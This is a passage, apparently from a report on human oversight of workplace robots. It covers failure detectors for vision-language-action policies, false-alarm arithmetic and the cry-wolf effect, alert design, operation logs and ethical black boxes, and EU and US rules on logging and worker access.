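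Designers can treat a loss of monitoring as a fault in its own right, so that the lamp changes when a camera fails or a cable comes loose. The lamp still won't change if the camera works but its software fails to recognise a hand in a wet glove, so "no fault detected" would be a more accurate label than "safe".

### Failure detection in robots with learned policies

A conventional robot program consists of steps, and an engineer can add a check to each one. After a grasp, for example, the program can check whether the gripper has closed completely, which would mean it isn't holding anything. Some newer robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A VLA has no separate "grasp" step to check, and it may carry on after a mistake. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows simulated robots that miss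 an object and then move as if putting it down.

Their detector uses the neural network's internal activity just before it produces a movement. The researchers collected runs, labelled each one only as a success or a failure, and trained a second, much smaller network to produce a failure score at every moment. They hoped failures would look similar across tasks, so the detector would also work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

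The failure score can drift during a normal run, so a fixed threshold would work badly. Gu and colleagues use a method called functional conformal prediction, which sets a different threshold for each moment *t*:

threshold(t) = average score of successful runs at t + margin(t)

The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 10 per cent, and the method sets the margin wide enough that at most 10 per cent of new successful runs should ever cross the threshold. This guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble the old ones. On three of the five test sets, which used unseen tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate.

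Gu and colleagues mainly report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The better version of their detector reached 78 per cent on unseen tasks in simulation. On a real arm, none of the detectors they compared exceeded 64 per cent on unseen tasks.

The later paper *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer detection and false-alarm rates. The researchers train a second copy of the robot's network and raise an alarm when the two copies' outputs for the next movement differ too much. They set the threshold so that about 90 per cent of successful runs in familiar conditions would raise no alarm. They then tested the detector mostly under changed conditions, such as new camera positions, different lighting or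 unfamiliar background objects. About 19 per cent of successful runs raised false alarms, roughly twice the intended rate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, was 72 per cent, which implies that the detector caught about 63 per cent of failures. Two rival methods that react to unfamiliar scenes raised alarms in 42 and 46 per cent of successful runs.

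*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness by training the *SAFE* detector and setting its thresholds on runs deliberately altered with added clutter or reworded instructions. This improved detection in simulation and on a real robot, but one comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters. On the real robot with one of the two VLAs, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are real, rose from 0.41 with the original detector to 0.54 with the improved one. A rule that declared every run a failure would be useless to a worker because its alert would never stop, yet it scored 0.73 because about 58 per cent of the runs failed (calculated from the rule's score).

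*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) combined a camera-based detector with a model that predicts where the robot's next movement will lead, and raised an alarm if either indicated a failure. Balanced accuracy was about 80 per cent, both on average in simulation and across three tasks on a real robot. It fell to 68 per cent on tasks absent from training, even though the researchers had set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks.

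Liu and colleagues also measured how early each detector raised its alarm, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. Detectors that raised alarms earlier were often less accurate. In one simulated test, Diff-DAgger raised its alarms on average 16 per cent of the way through failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. In another, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent, but its alarms came on average 81 per cent of the way through. *ReAP*'s alarms in simulation came on average 41 per cent of the way through.

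Training can also shift the balance between accuracy and early warning. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the *SAFE* detector with the same "failure" label on every moment of a failed run. It had 80 per cent balanced accuracy, but its average alarm came 93 per cent of the way through the run. With labels that rose gradually during the run, the average alarm came earlier, at 64 per cent, but balanced accuracy fell to 69 per cent. A detector's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a worker would have time to intervene.

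Even these figures measure time from the start of the run, not from the start of the failure. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers reviewed recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck, so they could compare that moment with the detector's alarm. Gu and colleagues did something similar and found some cases ambiguous, since a robot that freezes may recover or stay stuck. In the real-robot test by Liu and colleagues, the software only recorded alarms and did not change the robot's movements, so the results cover detection but not how a person would respond.

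### How many alerts are real

A good detector can still produce mostly false alerts if faults are rare. Let *p* be the share of hours with a dangerous fault, *d* the share of those faults that the machine detects, and *f* the share of fault-free hours with a false alarm. Counting at most one alert per hour:

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a robot has one dangerous fault per 1,000 hours, detects 95 per cent of such faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of fault-free hours. Over 1,000 hours, it raises an average of 0.95 real alerts and 9.99 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts are real. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these numbers.

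| Case | Faults per 1,000 hours | Detected | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 95% | 1% | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 100% | 1% | 1.00 | 9.99 | 9% |
| Fewer false alarms | 1 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 49% |
| Higher threshold, same sensor | 1 | 81% | 0.1% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 45% |
| More frequent faults | 10 | 95% | 1% | 9.50 | 9.90 | 49% |

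Perfect detection hardly changes the share, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to about half. But a designer can't always cut false alarms without losing some detection. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. The monitored quantity tends to be higher when there is a fault, but its values with and without a fault overlap. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms and misses some real faults. To improve both rates at once, the designer needs an indicator that separates the two cases better. Researchers measure this separation as

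d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The starting point in the table has a d′ of about 4.0. If the designer keeps the same sensor and only raises the threshold until false alarms fall to 0.1 per cent, detection drops to 81 per cent. The machine now misses about one fault in five instead of one in twenty.

A d′ of 4.0 is very good by the standards of learned robots. The average rates reported by Römer and colleagues correspond to a d′ of about 1.2. Their rates are per run, and about half the runs in their robot tests failed, or more in one simulation. At these rates, 77 per cent of the detector's alerts would be real if half of all runs failed, but only about 3 per cent would be real if one run in a hundred failed. Researchers usually test failure detectors on robots that fail often, because they need failures to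 study. A company would presumably not deploy such a robot, so workers are likely to see a much lower share of real alerts than researchers see in tests.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a real alert. Robots get stuck much more often than they become dangerous, so an alert that a robot is stuck can be right most of the time with the same sensors. If a manufacturer uses one signal for both, workers will see it mostly during harmless stoppages and will learn to expect the same when a rare dangerous fault occurs.

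### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways in which people depend on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, as when a worker goes over to a robot because its lamp is red. Reliance means not checking for oneself when the system is silent, as when a worker doesn't look at the robot because its lamp is green.

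*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested how false alarms and missed faults affect compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (trusting that silence means there is no fault). In the experiment, 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automatic diagnostic aid. When the aid tended to miss faults, it mainly reduced reliance, as one would expect, since people learn that silence can hide a fault. When it tended to give false alarms, it reduced both compliance and reliance, and overall performance suffered more. One would expect the drop in compliance, since people learn that an alert often means nothing. Reliance may have dropped too because people notice every false alarm, which interrupts them, and conclude that the whole system is poor.

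Reduced reliance may be useful on a factory floor if it means that workers keep watching the machine. The experts in the meat-cutting study rated the version with automatic safety checks as needing less monitoring than the version with a stop button. Their judgement favours reliance on a system that failed to detect a hand in three of 50 trials.

People find it hard to keep checking a system that rarely misses a fault. In the starting example, only about one silent hour in 20,000 contains an undetected fault, so a worker who checks during silence will almost never find anything and could reasonably stop. However, the 95 per cent detection rate covers only faults the designers anticipated and tested, and the system may miss other faults every time.

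### Experiments on the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less often or more slowly to alerts after many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About 90 per cent of the students responded in rough proportion to the share of real alarms, so they ignored many alarms when most were false. The rest tended to respond to all the alarms or none.

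Matching the response rate to the share of alerts that are real is often a poor strategy. If 9 per cent of alerts are real and a worker responds to 9 per cent of them without being able to tell which are real, she attends to about one real fault in eleven. She should check every time if checking takes ten seconds and someone could lose a hand to a missed fault, but it may be sensible to check fewer alerts if each check means a ten-minute walk.

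Field evidence from air traffic control is more reassuring. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed nearly 500 alerts about possible collisions at five American control centres. A little under half were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored real conflicts or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often begun to change an aircraft's course before the alert came.

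The two results are compatible. The controllers were trained professionals who could check an alert against the aircraft on their screens, while the students had only the alarm and had to guess. Workers near a robot fall somewhere between the two. They can dismiss a false "obstacle ahead" alert by glancing at the floor, but they can't see an overheating motor or a failing brake, so for those faults they are closer to the students. These experiments suggest that false alarms do the most harm when people can't quickly check them. None of the three studies involved people working near a robot, so the strength of the effect on a factory floor is still unknown.

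### Alerts that state a likelihood

A binary alert treats a borderline reading and an extreme one alike. A likelihood alert has several levels, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault", and can tell workers more without a better sensor. Suppose the lamp in the starting example turns amber at the original threshold and red at the higher one. Over 1,000 hours there would be about 1.8 red alerts, of which 45 per cent would be real, and about 9.1 amber alerts, of which 1.5 per cent would be real. A worker could go to every red alert immediately and check amber ones when she passes. However, about one in seven dangerous faults would appear only as amber.

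In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on participants who did a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers. The alarms, which conveyed likelihood through colour or synthetic speech, helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their load. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey compared likelihood alarms with binary ones. People complied more with the likelihood alarms, trusted them more, and did better at both the alarm task and their other task. They performed best when they could also check an alarm against the underlying data, which fits the air traffic results.

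Likelihood alerts work only if the faults they call "probable" are in fact probable. The meat robot's uncertainty percentage would need testing against real cuts before it could serve as one. Work by Rajaprakash and colleagues also suggests that, for a robot that uses machine learning, a likelihood set in one hall may be wrong in another with different lighting.

### Limits on the number of alarms

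Chemical plants and refineries have struggled with excessive alarms for decades. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, summarize their practice. Both consider an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator acceptable in normal running. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two alarms every ten minutes, and defines more than ten in ten minutes as a flood.

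The standard also reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that require a timely response from the operator. This rule may be more useful for robots than the numerical limits. A robot that halts for a passing pedestrian and then continues needs no help, so it should show its state on a display without raising an alarm.

Rate limits alone don't solve false alarms. A warehouse with 100 robots of the kind in the starting example, each running ten hours a day, would have about 11 alerts a day, ten of them false. One operator could receive them all and stay well below one alarm every ten minutes. The limits also come from control rooms, where answering alarms is a main part of the job. A person who carries loads or trims meat can presumably handle fewer.

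### Sending the alert to someone who can act

Most of the research above does not consider who receives an alert. A lamp on a robot alerts whoever is looking, who may be a bystander in the aisle with no authority to touch the machine. A message to a technician's phone reaches someone who can repair the robot but doesn't warn the worker who is about to squeeze past it.

It would make sense to route each fault alert to the people who can act on it, such as the person nearest to the pallet for a blocked path or the technician for a worn brake. If a fault makes the robot dangerous to approach, the people nearby need a warning to keep clear, and the technician needs a repair request. On the meat robot, the hand warning has to immediately reach the person whose hand it is, but the request to inspect a cut could go to a screen that covers several stations. The experiments described here did not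 compare ways of routing the same alerts.

### Messages that name the cause and the remedy

A message can also help the recipient work out what to do. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied which explanations help people without robotics training. Participants saw a household robot fail to pick up or place an object and received one of several kinds of explanation. The simplest only named the failed action. Others gave the reason, and the fullest also listed what the robot had already done. The fullest explanations helped participants most in identifying the failure and its solution. In a second experiment, explanations generated by a computer model for an unfamiliar office setting worked as well as ones written by hand.

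Identifying a solution on a screen is easier than carrying it out. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people filled a shelf together with a robot that sometimes failed and asked for help. The robot's explanations ranged from the failed action alone to the action with its cause and history. Whether people resolved a failure depended on the type of failure as well as the level of explanation, so fuller messages were not enough for every fault. How satisfied people were with an explanation also depended on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds. Someone who has heard the full explanation five times may need only "my gripper can't reach, so hand me the box".

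The earlier example for the halted robot, "path blocked: move pallet", is just as short, and the worker can check the cause and fix it.

Detectors for learned robots are poorly suited to writing such messages. The *SAFE* detector produces a single number, which can trigger a lamp but doesn't show whether the robot has dropped a pot or jammed a drawer. Liu and colleagues cite other detectors that use vision-language models to describe a failure in words, but many of these need far more computing power, which makes them harder to run continuously. A robot could use a fast detector to stop and a slower model to explain why. Developers would then have to test the explanations as well as the alarms, since a worker who trusts a wrong explanation may put her hands somewhere unsafe.

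## Operation logs and the laws that require them

A robot's lamp shows only its current state. By the time somebody asks why the robot stopped in an aisle, or why it failed to stop, the lamp has changed, and the operation log is the main evidence besides witnesses' memories. The log can help an engineer prevent another needless stop or an investigator find out how someone got hurt, but it can't help a worker who is deciding whether to squeeze a cart past the robot.

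### What a useful log contains

A log is useful if someone who wasn't there can work out from it what the robot detected, what its software concluded, what it did and what it displayed. The example in the table is the robot that halted because it mistook a reflection for an object.

| Entry | Example from the halted robot | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Laser scan and camera image | Whether anything was on the floor |
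| Estimate of the surroundings | "Object 1.2 m ahead" | Whether the software misread good sensor data |
| Chosen action and reason | Protective stop, obstacle | Whether the robot stopped deliberately or broke down |
| Displayed signal | Red lamp, one pulse a second | Whether people nearby had any warning |
| Fault codes | None | Whether the robot had detected a fault in itself |
| Software version | Release number and threshold settings | Whether an update has since changed the behaviour |
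| Human interventions | Stop button pressed at 14:03 | Whether a person or the robot ended the movement |

Sensor inputs and the robot's estimate need separate log entries. If the log holds only "object ahead", an engineer can't tell whether the robot halted for a pallet or a reflection. With the camera image also in the log, the engineer can see whether the floor was empty, just as the worker could.

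### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed a recorder of this kind in 2017 and called it an "ethical black box". They modelled it on the flight data recorder, which dates from 1958 and stores more than 1,000 measurements on modern aircraft.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. Each record has a date, a time and a checksum. It can also include motor commands and actual motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound clips, text commands and replies, and a decision code with a reason such as "obstacle detected".

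Most of these fields are optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft without storing any sensor data. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which reveals accidental damage, but anyone able to alter a record could also calculate a matching checksum.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that the device, by recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for software that chooses between written rules, but a vision-language-action model has no such rules to record. The *SAFE* researchers could compute a failure score from their models' internal activity, but they could not use that activity to explain why a failure happened.

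### A collision and a half-second clock error

Suppose a robot drives down an aisle at 1.6 metres per second and hits a worker who steps out of a side aisle. A ceiling camera shows her stepping into its path at 14:03:20.0, and the robot's log entry for the same time puts it 2.0 metres from her. At that speed, it needs 1.5 metres to stop (these figures are invented). The robot apparently had room to stop, so its sensors, software or brakes seem to be at fault.

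Now suppose the robot's clock was half a second fast. The log entry then dates from half a second before she stepped out, and in that time the robot travelled another

1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.8 m

The robot was therefore only 1.2 metres away when the worker appeared, and even immediate braking would not have prevented the collision. Suspicion shifts to the worker for stepping out, or to whoever let robots pass a blind corner at that speed. Both devices measured correctly, but their times were mistakenly compared as if they came from the same clock.

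The draft black box stores the robot's time next to the recorder's, which shows any difference between those two clocks but not between the robot's clock and the ceiling camera's. An investigator can often correct for the camera's offset by finding an event that appears in both records. The impact, for example, would appear in the video and as a jolt in the robot's accelerometer data.

Records need to be frequent as well as accurately timed. The draft's suggested default is one record every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors. At 1.6 metres per second, the robot covers 3.2 metres between records, which is more than the distance in dispute. Ten records a second would reduce the gap to 16 centimetres.

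Faster recording also fills the storage sooner, and a full recorder overwrites its oldest records. In the draft's example, 400 records at one every two seconds would cover just over 13 minutes. If a worker waited until the end of her shift to report a near miss, such a recorder would already have overwritten the records of it. A designer could have the robot copy the records from the minutes around every impact or protective stop into separate storage. The recorder would still overwrite events the robot failed to detect, unless workers could trigger a copy themselves.

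### Whether the worker had a warning

Suppose the same robot should have flashed amber before the crossing, and the worker says it didn't. A log that covers only sensor readings, speed and decisions can't show whether the lamp flashed. The design documents show what the lamp should have done, but a software error or a loose cable could have kept it off. The draft black box has no dedicated field for lamps, although a manufacturer could use one of the fields left free for its own data.

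The log should also record the command sent to the lamp separately from what the lamp did. The draft already makes this distinction for motors, and a sensor that measures the lamp's current could make it possible for lights. Even then, the log would show only that the lamp was lit. An investigator would have to visit the aisle to find out whether the worker could see the lamp, and ask her what she thought it meant.

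### A mock accident

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a black box in one of a series of staged accidents, with volunteers playing warehouse staff. "Paul", who wears a powered exoskeleton for lifting, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then resumes work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

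Two investigators who did not know the script inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the log. The recorder was designed to log 12 values per second, including signals from the wearer's arm muscles and the position, torque and temperature of the elbow joints, but an unplanned fault that day kept the muscle signals out of the log. All the values it did record had dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had disconnected it as part of the script.

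Paul was easy to blame because he had ignored his manager's advice and the company's safety rules, but the log supported him. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. A log can protect a worker from this, provided someone independent reads it.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour, but they could not be confident without the muscle signals. Even a complete log might have missed a push, because a push can last less than the one second between records and can come from the shoulders, which the recorder did not measure.

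The evidence for the power loss was also weaker than it first seemed, because a faulty recorder could produce the same zeros. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this, although they call the zeros "clear and unambiguous". They recommend a "heartbeat", a regular log entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. This would presumably work best if the recorder had its own battery, so that it kept recording after the heartbeat stopped.

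The investigators found the data hard to read and wanted a tool that could plot or replay them. They also wished they had looked at the log before the interviews, because they could have asked better questions. But they thought starting with the log was risky, because a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework for such investigations, so people new to the idea might have found the log harder to use.

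### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers logs as one part of transparency. It sets separate transparency levels, from 0 (none) to 5, for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. For users, the lowest levels concern documentation and training. At level 3 a user can ask why the system just did something, and at level 4 a user can ask what it would do in a given situation.

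A robot with an excellent log and no lamps could therefore reach a high level for investigators but only level 0 for bystanders. If a manufacturer advertises "level 4" without naming the group, a nearby worker learns very little from it. The levels describe what a system provides, so a high level doesn't prove that people understand the system.

### Learning from logs

Logs contribute to oversight mainly after an incident. Investigators in aviation and healthcare ask what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence, and Winfield and colleagues describe learning as the core purpose of these investigations. Most are local and routine, with airlines and hospitals conducting hundreds or thousands a year into minor incidents and near misses, often within days or weeks.

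A warehouse could do the same with its robots. In the earlier example, 100 robots raise about 11 alerts a day, ten of them false. If the log shows that six of the false alerts come from one shiny stretch of floor, the company can resurface the floor or change the route. Without locations in the log, the obvious remedy is to raise the alert threshold on every robot, which would miss more real faults. Recorded interventions can also guide training. If workers keep pressing the stop button on robots that are only waiting, they have probably misunderstood the waiting signal.

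Using logs to adjust alert thresholds can introduce a bias, because every false alarm leaves an entry but a missed fault leaves no fault code. An engineer who reviews only the alerts will keep seeing reasons to raise the threshold and hardly any to lower it. To find missed faults, the engineer needs the raw sensor readings and records of interventions, especially those in which someone stopped a robot whose lamp was green.

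There is little evidence that companies learn from robot logs in this way. The failure-detection researchers used recorded runs to set thresholds, but they did so in experiments rather than in a company's routine work. The mock investigation led to sensible recommendations, including a fail-safe for power loss and an alarm for failed muscle sensors, but nobody tested whether they would reduce accidents. The English National Health Service receives over two million incident reports a year, but that count doesn't show whether reporting makes care safer. A better test would compare sites that review their robot logs every week with sites that don't, and count how often the same stoppages and near misses recur.

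### Who may read the log

The manufacturer and the employer are likely to control the log. Both have a stake in the outcome of any investigation, and an injured worker may be unable to check their account. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) imagines a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian. The driver brakes just in time, but no record lets the driver or a safety representative find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system failed.

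A robot's log also records the people around it. The draft black box can store images and sound, and the exoskeleton's log was designed to include its wearer's muscle signals. In the mock investigation, investigators used the log as evidence on whether one employee had pushed another. An ordinary mobile robot's log could show how long someone stood in an aisle. If workers expect a manager to use the log to question them each time they press the stop button, some may hesitate to press it, which would make oversight worse.

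Aviation addresses this objection by allowing information from major accident investigations to be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Winfield and colleagues add that safety teams within organisations usually keep their data out of line management and disciplinary procedures, so that staff will speak openly. A warehouse could adopt the same rule, but workers would have to rely on the employer's word unless a law or a collective agreement backed it.

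Designers can also have robots collect less data. To explain a protective stop, a robot usually needs to record that a person was 1.2 metres away, but not her face. It could delete images from uneventful hours, though this would also delete images of any near misses it failed to detect. Giving workers' representatives the same access to the logs as managers would let them see what the employer knows and challenge its interpretation, though it wouldn't reduce monitoring.

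Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a worker can already request a copy of data about herself. This could include images of her, but probably not the robot's fault codes. In Germany, works councils have a say when employers introduce technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Its design requirements apply to manufacturers of new machines, so it will not add logs to most robots already in service.

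Annex III of the regulation contains two logging requirements:

- Control systems must keep a log of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into service. The log must be available for five years after each upload.
- Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems. Manufacturers must ensure that these data remain available for one year.

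It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that stops learning before it is sold. A robot that follows only hand-written rules probably falls outside the second requirement, even if it plans its own route.

Both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions give workers, safety representatives and injured people no right to read them. Limiting the records to this purpose also gives workers some protection, because an employer could hardly cite the recording duty as a reason for timing their breaks. The provisions don't clearly prevent a manufacturer from keeping a fuller log for repairs and investigations, but they don't require one. They also set no recording rate or clock accuracy and don't mention the displayed signal, so a compliant log might not show what happened in the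 aisle collision.

The regulation also requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt self-evolving machines so that they respond appropriately to people and, while running, communicate their planned actions to operators "in a comprehensible manner". Its examples are what the machine is going to do and why, which correspond to levels 1 and 2 of the SAT model. It does not specify what share of operators must understand the message.

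The regulation defines an "operator" as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. The worker with the cart does none of these things while she waits behind the robot. If she is in its danger zone, she is an "exposed person", but the duty to explain planned actions does not mention exposed persons. Pushing the robot aside might make her an operator, but she needs the explanation before she decides whether to push it.

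The regulation also supports oversight by assigned staff. It must be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe. Designers must avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration, which is reasonable because people have difficulty watching a machine that rarely fails.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has broader rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The design must allow the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must inform workers' representatives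 and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

These rules would have covered AI safety components in machines that require an outside conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. As a result, the Act's logging, oversight and worker-information duties no longer apply directly to AI systems that count as high-risk because of their role in machinery.

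The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, but that the outcome will depend on the Commission's text.

The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for other products, such as lifts and toys, until 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, the rules for machinery will apply no later than theirs, so the ETUC's objection that machinery has entered a two-year limbo is only partly right. The Machinery Regulation also requires safety decisions to be recorded, which the ETUC overlooks when it says the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The forklift in the ETUC's example might well have a record from 2027, but the driver would have no right to see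 it under that regulation, nor would she have had one under the AI Act's logging rules.

The ETUC has a stronger case on the content of the future rules. The Omnibus lists the articles that the Commission must carry over, including those on logging and the design of human oversight, but it leaves out Article 26, which requires employers to assign competent people to oversight and to inform workers. The omission makes some sense in a law addressed mainly to manufacturers, but nearby workers may lose an important protection for AI in machinery. Other laws on workplace safety and consultation still apply, though they were not written for AI.

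The AI Act will still cover some uses of robot logs. It treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, whether or not they are part of a machine, and the duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. An employer who feeds robot logs into such a system would then have to inform the workers, though the Act might not require this for the AI that stops the robot from hitting them.

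### The United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to these logging rules for workplace robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots and relies on general rules, such as those for machine guarding and cutting power before maintenance, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm. An employer who uses a dangerous robot can breach these rules, but they do not require the robot to record its decisions or explain its next move. Industry standards for robots are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

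US federal law requires many employers to keep a log of work-related injuries for five years. Employees and their representatives can request it and must receive a copy by the end of the next business day. This is faster and clearer access than EU law gives workers to a machine's safety record. But the injury log would show only that a robot hit someone, not what its sensors detected or whether its lamp was on. A near miss would not normally appear in it.

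Workers have a few indirect ways to obtain the robot's own log. A union can request information relevant to bargaining, including safety information, although most private-sector workers have no union. OSHA can demand records during an investigation. An injured worker who sues the manufacturer can seek the log through the court, but by the time a lawyer asks for it, a recorder that stores only the last few minutes or hours may have overwritten the record of the collision.

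## How status information changes workers' trust

Most workers will never read a robot's operation log and instead judge the robot by what they see it do and by what its lamps, screens and messages show. Researchers have mostly studied this judgement as trust. *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures* (Glawe, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that a machine will help someone reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable.

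Reliance is a behaviour. A worker relies on a robot when she leaves something to it that she could do or check herself, for instance when she walks in front of it without waiting for it to stop. (Alarm research uses the word more narrowly, to mean not checking while a warning system is silent.) Trust and reliance often go together, but a worker may rely on a robot she distrusts because her delivery target leaves no time to check it, or wait for a robot she trusts completely because the site rules require it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe workers to measure reliance.

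Status information should help workers match their trust to the robot's reliability, which may mean trusting it less. Too much trust may lead a worker to step in front of a robot that can't detect her, and too little may lead her to spend half her shift checking a machine that works. A display can help only if it shows workers something about how reliable the robot is in the current situation.

### A robot that has trouble with reflective floors

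Suppose a robot completes 99 per cent of its trips through clear aisles without a needless halt, but only 80 per cent of its trips over reflective floors. If 80 per cent of its trips past a worker's station are through clear aisles and the rest are over reflective floors, its overall success rate is about 95 per cent. A worker who knows only the overall rate will expect it everywhere. A display that shows the current condition and the robot's success rate in that condition lets her expect the right rate for each trip.

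| | Clear aisles | Reflective floors | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Needless halts | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Actual reliability | 99% | 80% | 95.2% |
| Reliability she expects without the display | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Reliability she expects with the display | 99% | 80% | 95.2% |

The display lowers the worker's trust in the robot by 15 points beside the reflective floor but leaves her average trust unchanged. A researcher who asked only about her overall trust, or only about her trust beside the reflective floor, might conclude that the display had failed.

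The display saves the worker time by helping her choose which trips to watch. Suppose that watching the robot on one trip takes her a minute and lets her clear a needless halt at once, while an unnoticed halt wastes ten minutes. Without the display, the expected loss per trip is 0.048 × 10, or about half a minute. That is less than the minute it takes to watch, so she never watches and loses 480 minutes over 1,000 trips. Watching every trip would take 1,000 minutes. With the display, she watches only the 200 trips over reflective floors, where the expected loss is two minutes per trip. She spends 200 minutes watching and loses 80 to halts in clear aisles, for a total of 280.

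A green lamp that means "operating normally" in both places would provide none of this benefit. A company that has found such a floor in its logs could provide the same information with a sign, which would work even when the robot fails to recognise the floor as reflective. Experienced workers may learn about such a place on their own. A display on the robot is more useful for newcomers, and for conditions nobody can see from outside, such as a dirty sensor.

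### Explaining a change of plan

A robot may do something unexpected for a good reason. *Transparency in HRI* (2021) treats the ability to explain actions, especially when serious errors are possible, as one aspect of a trustworthy system. This is reasonable, but people can also believe an explanation for a bad decision.

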